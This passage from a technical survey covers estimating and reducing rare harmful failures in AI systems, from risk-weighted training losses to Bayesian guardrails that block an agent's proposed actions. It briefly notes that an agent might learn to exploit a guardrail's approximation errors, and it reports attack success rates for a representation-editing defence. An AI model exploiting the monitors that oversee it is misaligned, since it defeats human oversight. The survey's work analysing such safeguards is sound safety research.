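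An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a failure is rare. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. No practical search could find an input that produces a chosen code, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. This is one reason they continue to study extrapolation from activations, even though importance sampling did better in their tests.

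### Errors in the simulator

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, divide the error of a simulated risk estimate into three parts:

true risk ≤ estimate + Δ_P + Δ_E + Δ_f

Δ_P comes from using the wrong probabilities for the situations, Δ_E from running a limited number of trials, and Δ_f from differences between the system's behaviour in the simulator and in reality. Importance sampling reduces only Δ_E.

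In the original fog example, suppose fog is present in 0.3% of encounters instead of the assumed 0.1%. Suppose also that the simulated fog is too thin, so the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in the simulator but 1% on the road. The engineers will estimate the failure rate at 0.001 × 0.005, or 5 in a million, when it is really 0.003 × 0.01, or 30 in a million. Running more trials will make them more confident in this estimate, but it will still be six times too low.

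He and colleagues suggest measuring the gap by comparing a system's control actions in the simulator and in reality. To reduce it, they suggest making the simulator more realistic or combining test environments that differ in accuracy. Road tests avoid the gap but are hard to do on a large scale. He and colleagues also propose proving mathematically that the system is safe in some situations, so engineers need to sample only the rest.

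Researchers can test a language model directly instead of simulating its behaviour, but the other inputs to the estimate can still be wrong. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so the estimate depends heavily on which wordings the test includes. They also use another model to judge which answers are harmful. If such a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, a true rate of one in 100,000 will appear 11 times as high.

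Estimating expected harm requires the simulator to model consequences as well. The driving experiment by Uesato and colleagues counted a scrape along a wall the same as a head-on crash. The formula used by He and colleagues allows different scores for different unsafe scenarios, but they give them all the same score for simplicity. To calculate a property loss for a real car, engineers would need to simulate the speed of each impact and the resulting injuries. If the simulated injuries are half as severe as real ones, the estimated harm will be half the true value, even if the failure rate is right.

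## Experiments that train models with risk-weighted losses

Engineers can also use estimates of how much harm each error does to guide training. The simplest methods multiply the loss on each case by the case's severity or sample severe cases more often. In several experiments, changing the training data had more effect than changing the loss weights, particularly in large neural networks. Most of this work assumes that engineers already know how harmful each error is, so it tests whether that knowledge helps but doesn't address how to get it.

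### Weighting and resampling

The two methods that Abrecht and colleagues describe, weighting and oversampling, give the same average loss. They can still behave differently because engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each small random batch of cases. The gradient of the loss on that batch sets the direction and size of the update.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compare the two methods mathematically. Suppose that mild and severe cases make up shares f₁ and f₂ of the data, and a₁ and a₂ of the total weight. For a model with one parameter and gradients g₁ and g₂ for the two kinds of case,

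average gradient, either method = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂

variance with resampling = a₁g₁² + a₂g₂² − (average)²

variance with weighting = (a₁²/f₁)g₁² + (a₂²/f₂)g₂² − (average)²

For example, suppose 1% of cases are severe and each counts 99 times as much as a mild one, so that each kind has half the total weight. If the gradient is 1 for severe cases and −1 for mild ones, the average is 0 with either method, but the variance is 1 with resampling and about 25 with weighting. Resampling produces equal steps in both directions about equally often, while weighting produces about 99 steps of 0.5 in one direction for every step of 50 in the other.

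One of those large steps can undo a lot of training. An and colleagues study a loss with two minima, where which one is better depends on a group that makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample. Their stability formulas imply that training stays near the better minimum at learning rates (step sizes) up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 1/3 with weighting. In a simulation at a rate of 0.5, weighted training started close to the better minimum and ended at the worse one. Engineers can reduce the learning rate, but training then takes longer.

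Resampling adds no new information, and a network that sees the same ten severe images thousands of times may memorise them. New images of severe situations are more useful, if engineers can work out which situations to collect or simulate.

### How much harm a perception error causes

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculate the harm from each perception error by simulating the whole system. A perception network estimates the state of the world, such as the position of another aircraft, and a fixed controller acts on the estimate. If the true state is s and the network makes an error ε, the controller acts as though the state were s + ε. The risk function ρ(s, ε) measures the later harm from making that error in that state.

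To compute it, Corso and colleagues divide the possible states into a grid and work backwards from the end of an episode, where the cost is known. At each earlier step, they look up what the controller would do after each error and which states could follow, then combine the cost distributions already calculated for those states. The calculation assumes a distribution for later errors, which may not match the errors the finished network makes, so Corso and colleagues can use CVaR instead of the mean to be more cautious. A setting α controls how much CVaR concentrates on the worst outcomes.

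The training loss for an estimate ŝ is

L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + λ × ρ(s, ŝ − s)

where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the importance of risk. Unlike a severity weight, the added term can distinguish between two errors of the same size in the same state. If every error in a state carries the same risk, the term has no effect on training there, however high that risk is.

When a motor holds a pendulum upright, the direction of an error in the estimated angle affects safety. The network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from two camera frames, and the system fails if the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees. Suppose it leans 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). If the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards the vertical. If the network estimates 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. An ordinary squared loss penalises both errors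 equally because each is 0.2 radians.

The risk function also helps engineers choose training examples. Corso and colleagues sample each state in proportion to

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

which is the difference between the risk of the worst error and the risk of no error. A pendulum that is certain to fall has a high risk but a weight of 0, because accurate perception can't save it. Sampling by severity alone would waste examples on such states.

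Corso and colleagues measured the average number of steps before failure, up to a maximum of 500. They tried five values of α.

| Method | Ordinary training | Best value of α | Other values of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk term in the loss, 10,000 examples | 234 | 492 | 391 to 489 |
| Risk-driven choice of 50 examples | 152 | 500 | 273 to 438 |

Every value of α improved on ordinary training, but performance fell when α was too high. Corso and colleagues suggest that if the risk function always assumes the worst future, failure may seem unavoidable in every state, so there is no incentive for accuracy. With only 50 examples, the results also varied widely between runs, so the exact ranking of the settings is unreliable.

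### Avoiding other aircraft

In their larger experiment, a small aircraft uses a camera to detect other aircraft so that a controller can make it climb or descend to avoid them. Failing to detect one can cause a collision. Corso and colleagues treat false alarms as a matter of efficiency and leave them out of the risk function, but the ordinary loss still penalises them.

A detector gives a confidence score p̂ and reports an aircraft if the score exceeds a threshold. The jump at the threshold has no useful slope for training, so the risk term uses a weighted average instead:

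ρ(s, p̂) = p̂ × (risk if detected) + (1 − p̂) × (risk if missed)

Training therefore raises the score most where detection makes the greatest difference, which is when the aircraft has just enough time to avoid a collision.

Corso and colleagues used each method to train three detectors, each on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near-collision if neither aircraft took action. A near-collision means the aircraft come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of each other. In the table, precision is the share of detections that are real aircraft, and recall is the share of aircraft that the network detects in a separate set of images.

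| Training method | Near-collisions compared with baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | n/a | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk term in the loss | slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Risk-driven images | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The safer detectors had nearly the same precision and recall as the baseline, so they were not simply reporting more aircraft everywhere. They made about as many errors, but fewer led to near-collisions, an improvement that precision and recall mostly do not reflect.

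However, the 33% may overstate the benefit of risk weighting. The risk-driven images used the same ranges of speed and relative heading as the test encounters, while the baseline images showed aircraft in random positions and orientations. Some of the improvement could come from training on images that resembled the test. Another detector, trained on images of similar encounters without risk weighting, would have separated the two effects.

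Corso and colleagues also knew how the aircraft moved and what the controller would do, and all the test encounters followed straight lines, so the risk function was probably close to correct. The experiment shows that such a function can improve training, but it does not show how well the method works when engineers have to estimate the function from a few real accidents. Corso and colleagues stress that their method does not guarantee safety.

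### Correcting perception while a car drives

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use risk after training rather than during it. Their simulated car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. A second network learns which true states could have produced a given perception output. The controller acts on the riskiest of these states, for example the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead.

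The risk of a state is the largest of three scores, each a constant divided by the distance from an unsafe limit. The constants are 0.2 for the car's heading, 0.4 for its position in the lane and 0.4 for its distance from the car ahead. Miao and colleagues chose them by trial and error.

The experiment covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the learned perception, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 (73%) of the other 45 safe. Journeys in those 33 combinations took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car was not staying safe just by stopping.

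Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the predicted set always contains the true state. In the 12 remaining scenarios, the set missed the true state at some point. Even on separate test data, it contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. One of the three controllers accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for none, so the correction's success also depends on the controller.

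The proof also requires that any action that keeps a riskier state safe would keep a less risky one safe. This is difficult to guarantee with hand-chosen risk scores. In one of the paper's illustrations, risk is the distance from the lane's centre, so a car near the left edge and a car near the right edge have the same risk but need to steer in opposite directions.

### Penalties for breaking a rule

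Engineers who can't calculate a risk function may still be able to add a penalty for breaking a rule, like the earlier penalty for braking too weakly. Corso and colleagues cite related work by Fischer and others, whose 2019 system DL2 trains networks with logical rules. Engineers can combine simple penalties into more complex ones. If two penalties are each 0 when their rule holds and positive otherwise, their sum is 0 only when both rules hold, and their product is 0 when at least one does.

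Such a penalty acts only on the inputs tried during training. A network can satisfy the rule on every training image and break it on a new one, so engineers have to measure how often the trained network satisfies the rule on new images. Even if they find no violations in 10,000 new images, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per million by the statistical rule of three.

### Why weights fade in large networks

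Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that loss weights can lose their effect as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights no longer had this effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

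The effect fades because a large network can label every training image correctly, so it doesn't have to sacrifice mild cases to get severe ones right. Training nevertheless continues to adjust the boundary between the classes. The margin m measures how strongly a model's output favours the correct label. Once m is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

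A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 100, or about 4.6. This matters when margins are around 5, but hardly at all when they are around 500.

For example, suppose a detector has to place a boundary between one image with a pedestrian and one without. The two images' margins add up to M, which grows during training because larger outputs reduce the loss further. If the pedestrian image has a weight of 100, minimising the total loss makes its margin 4.6 larger than the other image's. The table gives the pedestrian image's share of M, where 50% means the boundary is halfway between the images. The last column uses a loss of 1/m instead.

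| Sum of the margins, M | Pedestrian's share with loss e^(−m) | Pedestrian's share with loss 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 91% |
| 100 | 52% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50.2% | 91% |

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory of why the effect of the weights fades during training. When a linear model can separate the classes, its decision boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between them, whatever the weights are.

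L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, stops the margins from growing and so preserves part of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton confirmed this in experiments, but they object that the weights' influence then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to harm. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. A later study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that L2 regularisation restored some of it in a task with two balanced classes, but none when the classes were imbalanced.

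Removing some training images of one animal changed the predictions, and loss weights did not correct the resulting imbalance. This fits the aircraft experiment, in which new images helped more than a new loss term. However, the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the risk term of Corso and colleagues depends on the kind of error as well as the case.

Engineers can also stop training before the effect of the loss weights fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. With an ordinary loss, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but did not separate the rare ones from each other until step 183. With a weighted loss, it had progressed evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both losses lead to the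 same solution, and the weights change only the order of learning.

The weights' influence may take much longer to fade than a normal training run lasts. Developers typically adapt BERT, a language model, to a new task in three or four passes through the data. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment, the predictions of the most unevenly weighted versions took over 100 passes to settle. Weights can also continue to influence a network that can't fit all its training data, because they can affect which errors it still makes.

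### Losses that keep the weights effective

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the fading to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. The paper replaces the exponential tail of cross-entropy with a polynomial one, such as 1/m, which keeps the boundary in place in the table above. On images of cats and dogs and of faces, networks trained to fit all the data had up to 9% better test accuracy with this loss than with weighted cross-entropy.

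But the weights in this method no longer represent relative harm. In Wang and colleagues' theory, a class with a tenth as many examples as the other needs a weight of about 1,000, the cube of the imbalance. Their experiments also worked best with exaggerated weights. So even if a missed pedestrian is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, engineers can't assume 1,000 is the right weight.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, instead multiply the model's output by a factor that depends on the class. For two classes, their loss is

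ω × log(1 + e^(ι − Δm))

where ω is an ordinary weight, ι an added constant and Δ the new factor, each with its own value for each class. They prove that for linear models on separable data, only Δ affects the final boundary. If Δ is 0.1 for pedestrian images and 1 for the rest, pedestrian images end up with ten times the margin, or 91% of the total in the example.

At the start of training, the same factor has the opposite of its intended effect. A Δ of 0.1 also reduces the gradients of pedestrian images, so they count a tenth as much as the others. Kini and colleagues use the constant ι to counteract this. The combined loss outperformed earlier methods in their experiments with imbalanced classes, but engineers have to find suitable values by trial and error. When Wang and colleagues tested it on cats and dogs, it reached 58.6% accuracy with settings from the published range and about ten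 percentage points more after a wider search.

Moving the decision threshold after training avoids these difficulties. But it relies on well-calibrated probabilities, and a network with very large margins gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. A new threshold also can't help the network learn features it needs for the severe cases.

### Severity and harm in language models

Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, apply severity weights to ten small language models that answer patients' questions. They trained the models on 32,000 questions with answers from health professionals. Another model estimated the probability that each question was non-critical, neutral or critical. In the "balanced" setting, the weight on the answer is

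w = 0.5 × P(non-critical) + 1 × P(neutral) + 1.5 × P(critical)

With this setting, one model, AraGPT2-Base, reached a reported performance of 66.1%, compared with 59.7% after ordinary training and 54.0% before any training on the medical data. The balanced setting gave the best result for all ten models.

The weights are unlikely to explain such a large gain. The severity classifier was only about 52% accurate, and its probabilities in the published examples are nearly equal. A question about a lump in the neck, for which the professional recommends seeing a cancer specialist, has a weight of 1.02, while one about inflamed gums and tooth decay has a weight of about 0.96. If these examples are typical, the weighted loss is almost the same as the ordinary one.

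The results are also odd. AraGPT2-Medium scored 60.5% with a mild setting, 67.2% with the balanced setting and 60.6% with a strong one, even though the balanced weights lie halfway between the other two. Differences between training runs could produce this jump, and the results include no error bars. Alansary and colleagues do not name the performance measure or report critical cases separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models gave safer answers to the patients who most needed them.

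The method gives every word in an answer the same weight, so even with accurate severity labels, a wrong drug dose would count no more than a clumsy phrase in the same answer. A property loss would have to penalise the wrong dose more, because it is more likely to hurt the patient.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who studied polynomial losses) tested 21 language models on 10,000 questions and scored each answer's error from 0 to 4. Models with similar accuracy differed considerably in how often their errors were severe, which an error rate alone would not show. Failures to retrieve a fact made up 71% of mild errors, while fabrication was the most common type of severe error, at 39%. Training that reduces the number of errors might therefore remove mostly mild ones.

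Developers can also apply harm weights after a model has been trained. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method that edits a language model's internal representations of harmful concepts as the model generates text, with stronger edits for concepts that have higher harmfulness scores. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, the researchers instead gave every harmful concept a weight of 1.

| Test set and weights | Successful attacks | Safe answers damaged, out of 200 |
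|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, harmfulness scores | 41% | 10 |
| WildGuard, equal weights | 17% | 30 |
| S-Eval, harmfulness scores | 10% | 13 |
| S-Eval, equal weights | 2% | 49 |

Equal weights blocked more attacks but damaged more harmless answers, so the researchers kept the harmfulness scores as weights. But if most scores are below 1, the weighted edit is weaker overall. A weaker edit with equal weights might give the same balance between safety and quality, and the comparison doesn't rule this out because both versions used the same strength setting. The percentages also count every successful attack equally, so they don't show whether the attacks that still succeeded were the less harmful ones.

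## What goes wrong when the hypothesis space is incomplete

Weights, resampling and risk terms change which model is selected, but they don't add models to the hypothesis space. If every model in the space makes a certain kind of error, training can change the form of that error but can't remove it. Similarly, if a system assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world and all of them are false, it can give nearly all the probability to one that badly underestimates the risk.

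### Estimation error and approximation error

Let ĥ be the model hypothesis that training selects, h* the best one in the space, and R* the lowest expected risk that any function of the inputs could achieve. The excess risk of ĥ is then

R(ĥ) − R* = [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(h*) − R*]

The estimation error, R(ĥ) − R(h*), comes from choosing a model using limited data. The approximation error, R(h*) − R*, arises because the hypothesis space may not contain a model that achieves the lowest possible risk, R*.

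Suppose a car records video, but every model in the hypothesis space of its pedestrian detector takes a single frame as input. At night, some pedestrians and some roadside posts appear as the same dim shape in a single frame, and only movement between frames distinguishes them. In 100,000 encounters, the car meets 1,000 dim shapes, of which 100 are pedestrians. Every model must treat all 1,000 alike. A needless stop incurs a loss of 1 unit.

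| Response to dim shapes | Misses | Needless stops | Loss if a miss costs 1 | Loss if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Stop | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Compare frames (outside the space) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal costs, training selects a model that drives on. If a miss costs more than 9 units, training selects one that stops. At 1,000 units per miss, stopping reduces the loss from 100,000 to 900. But once the detector stops for every dim shape, raising the weight on misses to a million has no further effect. The remaining 900 units are approximation error, which engineers can remove only by adding models that compare frames.

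More data reduces only the estimation error. If the training set contains 20 dim shapes, there is a 12% chance that none of them is a pedestrian. Driving on then has an empirical risk of 0, whatever the weight, and choosing it leads to an estimation error of 99,100 units per 100,000 encounters. With 200 dim shapes, the chance that none is a pedestrian is less than one in a billion, but the 900 needless stops remain.

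If the car recorded only single frames, even the best possible function of its inputs would cause 900 needless stops. R* would then include those 900 units, and the approximation error would be 0. A detector can therefore have no excess risk and still do harm that a better sensor would prevent.

### Bayesian learning when every world hypothesis is false

A system that reasons about the world can use Bayes' rule to update its degree of belief in each world hypothesis h:

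P(h | data) = P(h) × P(data | h) / P(data)

P(h) is the prior, the degree of belief before the data, and P(h | data) is the posterior. If the cases are independent and the true hypothesis is in the space with a prior above 0, the posterior converges on the truth. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, point out that if the truth is outside the space, the posterior instead concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy to the truth:

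D(h) = Σ_z P_true(z) × ln[ P_true(z) / P_h(z) ]

Here z is a possible observation. The formula weights each observation by how often it occurs and doesn't include severity. A hypothesis that fits common cases well can therefore end up with nearly all the belief, even if it is disastrously wrong about a rare case.

For example, suppose the space contains only two world hypotheses, with equal priors. One gives a harm rate of 0.001 in every case, and the other a rate of one in a million. In truth, harm always occurs in a context that arises once in 10,000 cases and never occurs outside it, so the true average is 100 harms per million cases. The table shows what the system would conclude from each of three possible records of 10,000 cases.

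| Harms in 10,000 cases | Chance of this record | Posterior odds | Predicted harms per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 22,000 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.05 |
| 1 | 37% | 22 to 1 for the lower rate | 45 |
| 2 | 18% | 46 to 1 for the higher rate | 980 |

A clean record has a probability of 99% under the lower rate and about 0.0045% under the higher one, which gives the odds of 22,000 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. The predicted risk is then about one hundredth of the true average and about one millionth of the risk in the rare context, where harm is certain.

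More data of the same kind makes this worse. A million cases would typically include about 100 harms. The lower rate implies about 1 harm and the higher rate about 1,000, so both fit very badly, but the lower rate fits better. The posterior odds in its favour would be about 10¹³⁴ to 1, and the system would still predict one harm per million cases despite the 100 in the data.

Adding a third flat rate of 0.0001 would correct the average but not the prediction for the rare context, which would still be 10,000 times too low. A credal set of flat rates has the same weakness. The space needs a hypothesis in which the risk depends on the context.

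A heavier loss doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose a precaution adds 1 unit of loss per case and prevents a harm of 100,000 units. The true expected harm is 10 units per case, but after a record without harm the system calculates about 0.1 and skips the precaution. If engineers multiply the severity by 100, the system calculates about 10 and takes the precaution every time, because it can't tell the rare harmful context from the others. This adds 1 unit of loss per case, whereas a system that recognised the rare context and took the precaution only there would add an average of 0.0001.

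The posterior may also never settle. In an example from Bengio and colleagues' appendix, a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the only hypotheses with a prior above 0 are that the chance of heads is p and that it is 1 − p. The posterior then swings for ever between near-certainty in one and in the other. With p = 0.7, the median odds after 100 tosses are about 160 to 1 in favour of whichever false hypothesis is ahead.

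### A cautious hypothesis as a bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail, a program that blocks an AI system's proposed action if the probability of harm may be too high. In their setup, one of the hypotheses about the world is correct, but it is unknown which. A vote among the hypotheses may overrule the correct one. Always using the hypothesis that predicts the most harm would be safe but might block every action. Their guardrail therefore considers only hypotheses that are still plausible and uses the one that gives the highest probability of harm.

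For independent data, it selects the hypothesis h̃ that maximises

P(h | data) × P(harm | x, h)

where x is the context, including the proposed action. They prove that, once there are enough data,

P(harm | x, h_true) ≤ P(harm | x, h̃)

The proof uses the fact that, with enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, so another hypothesis can have a larger product only if it assigns a higher probability to harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

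We can see the benefit by adding the true hypothesis to the worked example with a prior of 1% and dividing the rest equally between the two flat rates. If the system can recognise the rare context, and that context has not come up in 10,000 clean cases, the posterior is about 2% for the true hypothesis and 98% for the flat rate of one in a million.

In the rare context, averaging over the hypotheses gives a 2% probability of harm, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action. The cautious rule compares 0.02 × 1 for the true hypothesis with 0.98 × 0.000001 for the lower flat rate. The first product is larger, so the rule selects the true hypothesis, predicts certain harm and blocks the action. In ordinary contexts it selects the lower flat rate and allows the action. The rule works here even before the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, although the theorem doesn't guarantee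 that.

An agent's data are usually not independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the posterior of the true hypothesis rarely falls far below its prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times the prior. They rank the hypotheses by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(h_true), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

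P(harm | x, h_true) ≤ max over the kept h of P(harm | x, h)

at every time and in every context. In the example, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. With α = 0.0004, the guardrail keeps the true hypothesis and the lower flat rate, and drops the higher one.

Both theorems require the true hypothesis to be in the space with a prior above 0. If it is missing, the independent-data rule gives a "bound" of one in a million for the rare context, where the true probability is 1. The other rule gives the same figure, or 0.001 if α is small enough to keep both flat rates.

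### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features increase the reward. The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible lists and learns from the rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. This imitates a conflict between pursuing profit and staying safe. The team ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

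The test compared the two cautious rules with a guardrail that averages over the hypotheses and one that uses the true probabilities. With α close to 0, the dependent-data rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. Although the independent-data rule's assumptions didn't hold in this test, it was about as conservative as the dependent-data rule with a low α.

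The guarantee applies only for small, conservative values of α. Since each list has a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. With a large α, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Even the guardrail with access to the ground truth allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. If every action has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is about 93%. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't limit the total risk unless engineers also account for the number of actions.

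The true list was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the hypothesis space is incomplete.

### Whether anyone can check the assumption

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an undated draft about this bound, argues that the reasoning is circular. To confirm that the space contains the true hypothesis, engineers would have to show that the system can model the world accurately wherever harm might occur. If they could show that, they would already have solved much of the problem the bound is meant to solve. The online forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written by language models.

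The theorems guarantee nothing if the truth is outside the hypothesis space, but engineers can sometimes discover that it is. In the worked example, 100 harms in a million cases have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁸ under the lower flat rate and even less under the higher one. Comparing the record with these predictions shows that both hypotheses are false, which the posterior odds alone don't reveal. A clean record of 10,000 cases gives no such warning, because the lower rate predicts it. Such checks can therefore expose an incomplete space after harm has occurred, but often not before.

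Bengio and colleagues also note that calculating the posterior exactly is usually impossible, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Some simple hypotheses may also fit any amount of data while treating harmless actions as harmful, and a cautious guardrail would then block those actions indefinitely. They suggest that a human mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

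### The assumptions of the 2026 predictor paper

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that would approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. The training data would distinguish facts, such as measurements, from records that somebody made a claim. This should teach the network to estimate whether a claim is true instead of imitating the people who make it.

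Their argument that the network would be accurate still requires the hypothesis space to contain a correct model of the world. They defend this assumption by making the space large enough to include every causal model that natural language, mathematics or computer code can express, and therefore every known scientific model.

A larger space makes the assumption more plausible but weakens the 2024 bound. The prior falls exponentially with description length. If each extra bit halves it, a correct model that is 100 bits longer than a simple false one starts with about 10⁻³⁰ of its weight. The bound would then require an α below 10⁻³⁰, and the guardrail would have to consider a vast number of false hypotheses, including some that predict harm from harmless actions.

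The 2026 paper's main safety theorem is about a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors combine to cause a specific harm. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

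In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both factors to be small. They consider only harms that require many coordinated errors, which should make R small. Training would also never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so it would not directly favour dangerous predictors, which should keep C small.

They illustrate the first point with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure could be far too low, because a single false belief about which remarks harm vulnerable people could cause all 10,000 errors.

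If the posterior contains that false belief, the predictor isn't dangerous under the theorem's definition. A predictor is dangerous only if, with its guardrail in place, it raises the risk of the specified harm too far according to the posterior. In the worked example, a predictor that perfectly reproduced the posterior from the two flat rates would not count as dangerous, even though it would give a risk of one in a million where harm is certain. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, and they exclude honest mistakes due to a lack of data.

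The theorem therefore can't replace the assumption that the truth is in the hypothesis space. Its own assumptions are also hard to check, because nobody can calculate C or R directly. A search that finds many dangerous predictors would show that R is large, but an unsuccessful search wouldn't prove that R is small.

### Adding a catch-all hypothesis

One possible remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that stands for "none of the above". To use it in Bayes' rule, engineers have to decide how probable each observation would be if it were true. Suppose that in the worked example, the catch-all is a fixed but unknown harm rate, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. It has a prior of 1%, and the two flat rates share the remaining 99%.

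The catch-all hypothesis helps after harm has occurred. With 100 harms in a million cases, almost all the posterior probability moves to the catch-all, which predicts about 101 harms per million, close to the true average. But after 10,000 clean cases, the catch-all's posterior probability is only about two in a million, and the predicted risk hardly changes. With either record, the prediction for the rare context is far too low.

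Engineers could instead give the catch-all hypothesis a permanent weight of 1% and have it predict certain harm. The predicted risk would then be at least 1% in every case, so a system that acts only when predicted risk is below 1% would never act. To be useful, the catch-all needs more weight in unfamiliar contexts than in familiar ones, so engineers still need a way to recognise unfamiliar contexts.

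### A world model with stated limits

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers give quantitative guarantees for AI systems using three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Developers should specify where the world model applies and how uncertain each part is, so that people or software can monitor its assumptions while the system runs.

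In the worked example, engineers could state that the flat rates apply only to the kinds of context in the record. If a monitor flagged the rare context as new, the system could switch to a safe fallback. This would fail if the monitor measured only features that the rare context shares with ordinary ones.

A world model can also do without some probabilities. For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of possible behaviours and checking that the specification holds for each one. For example, a car's world model could allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to running speed. The verifier would have to prove that the car can avoid a collision in every case, including those absent from the data. This protects against rare behaviour inside the set, but a cyclist may move faster than the set allows, and a larger set makes the car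 more cautious.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models by how much safety each kind would provide. The scale runs from having no explicit model, through learned black-box simulators and causal models that experts have audited, to models with a proven link to the laws of physics. At the top are specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no world model. These avoid the risk of misspecifying the world model, but a requirement such as "the car hits nobody" depends on facts about the world, so it can't be specified this way.

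Critics may object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a property proven for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million, this gives a 99% chance of no errors in 10,000 steps but only 37% in a million. Engineers also need evidence for the value of ε. By the rule of three, 10,000 steps without an error show only that ε is below about 0.0003, which guarantees only a 5% chance that the next 10,000 steps will be error-free.

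They also reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to hidden assumptions, because other people can examine it and look for what is missing, though they may not find everything.

### Declining to act in unfamiliar situations

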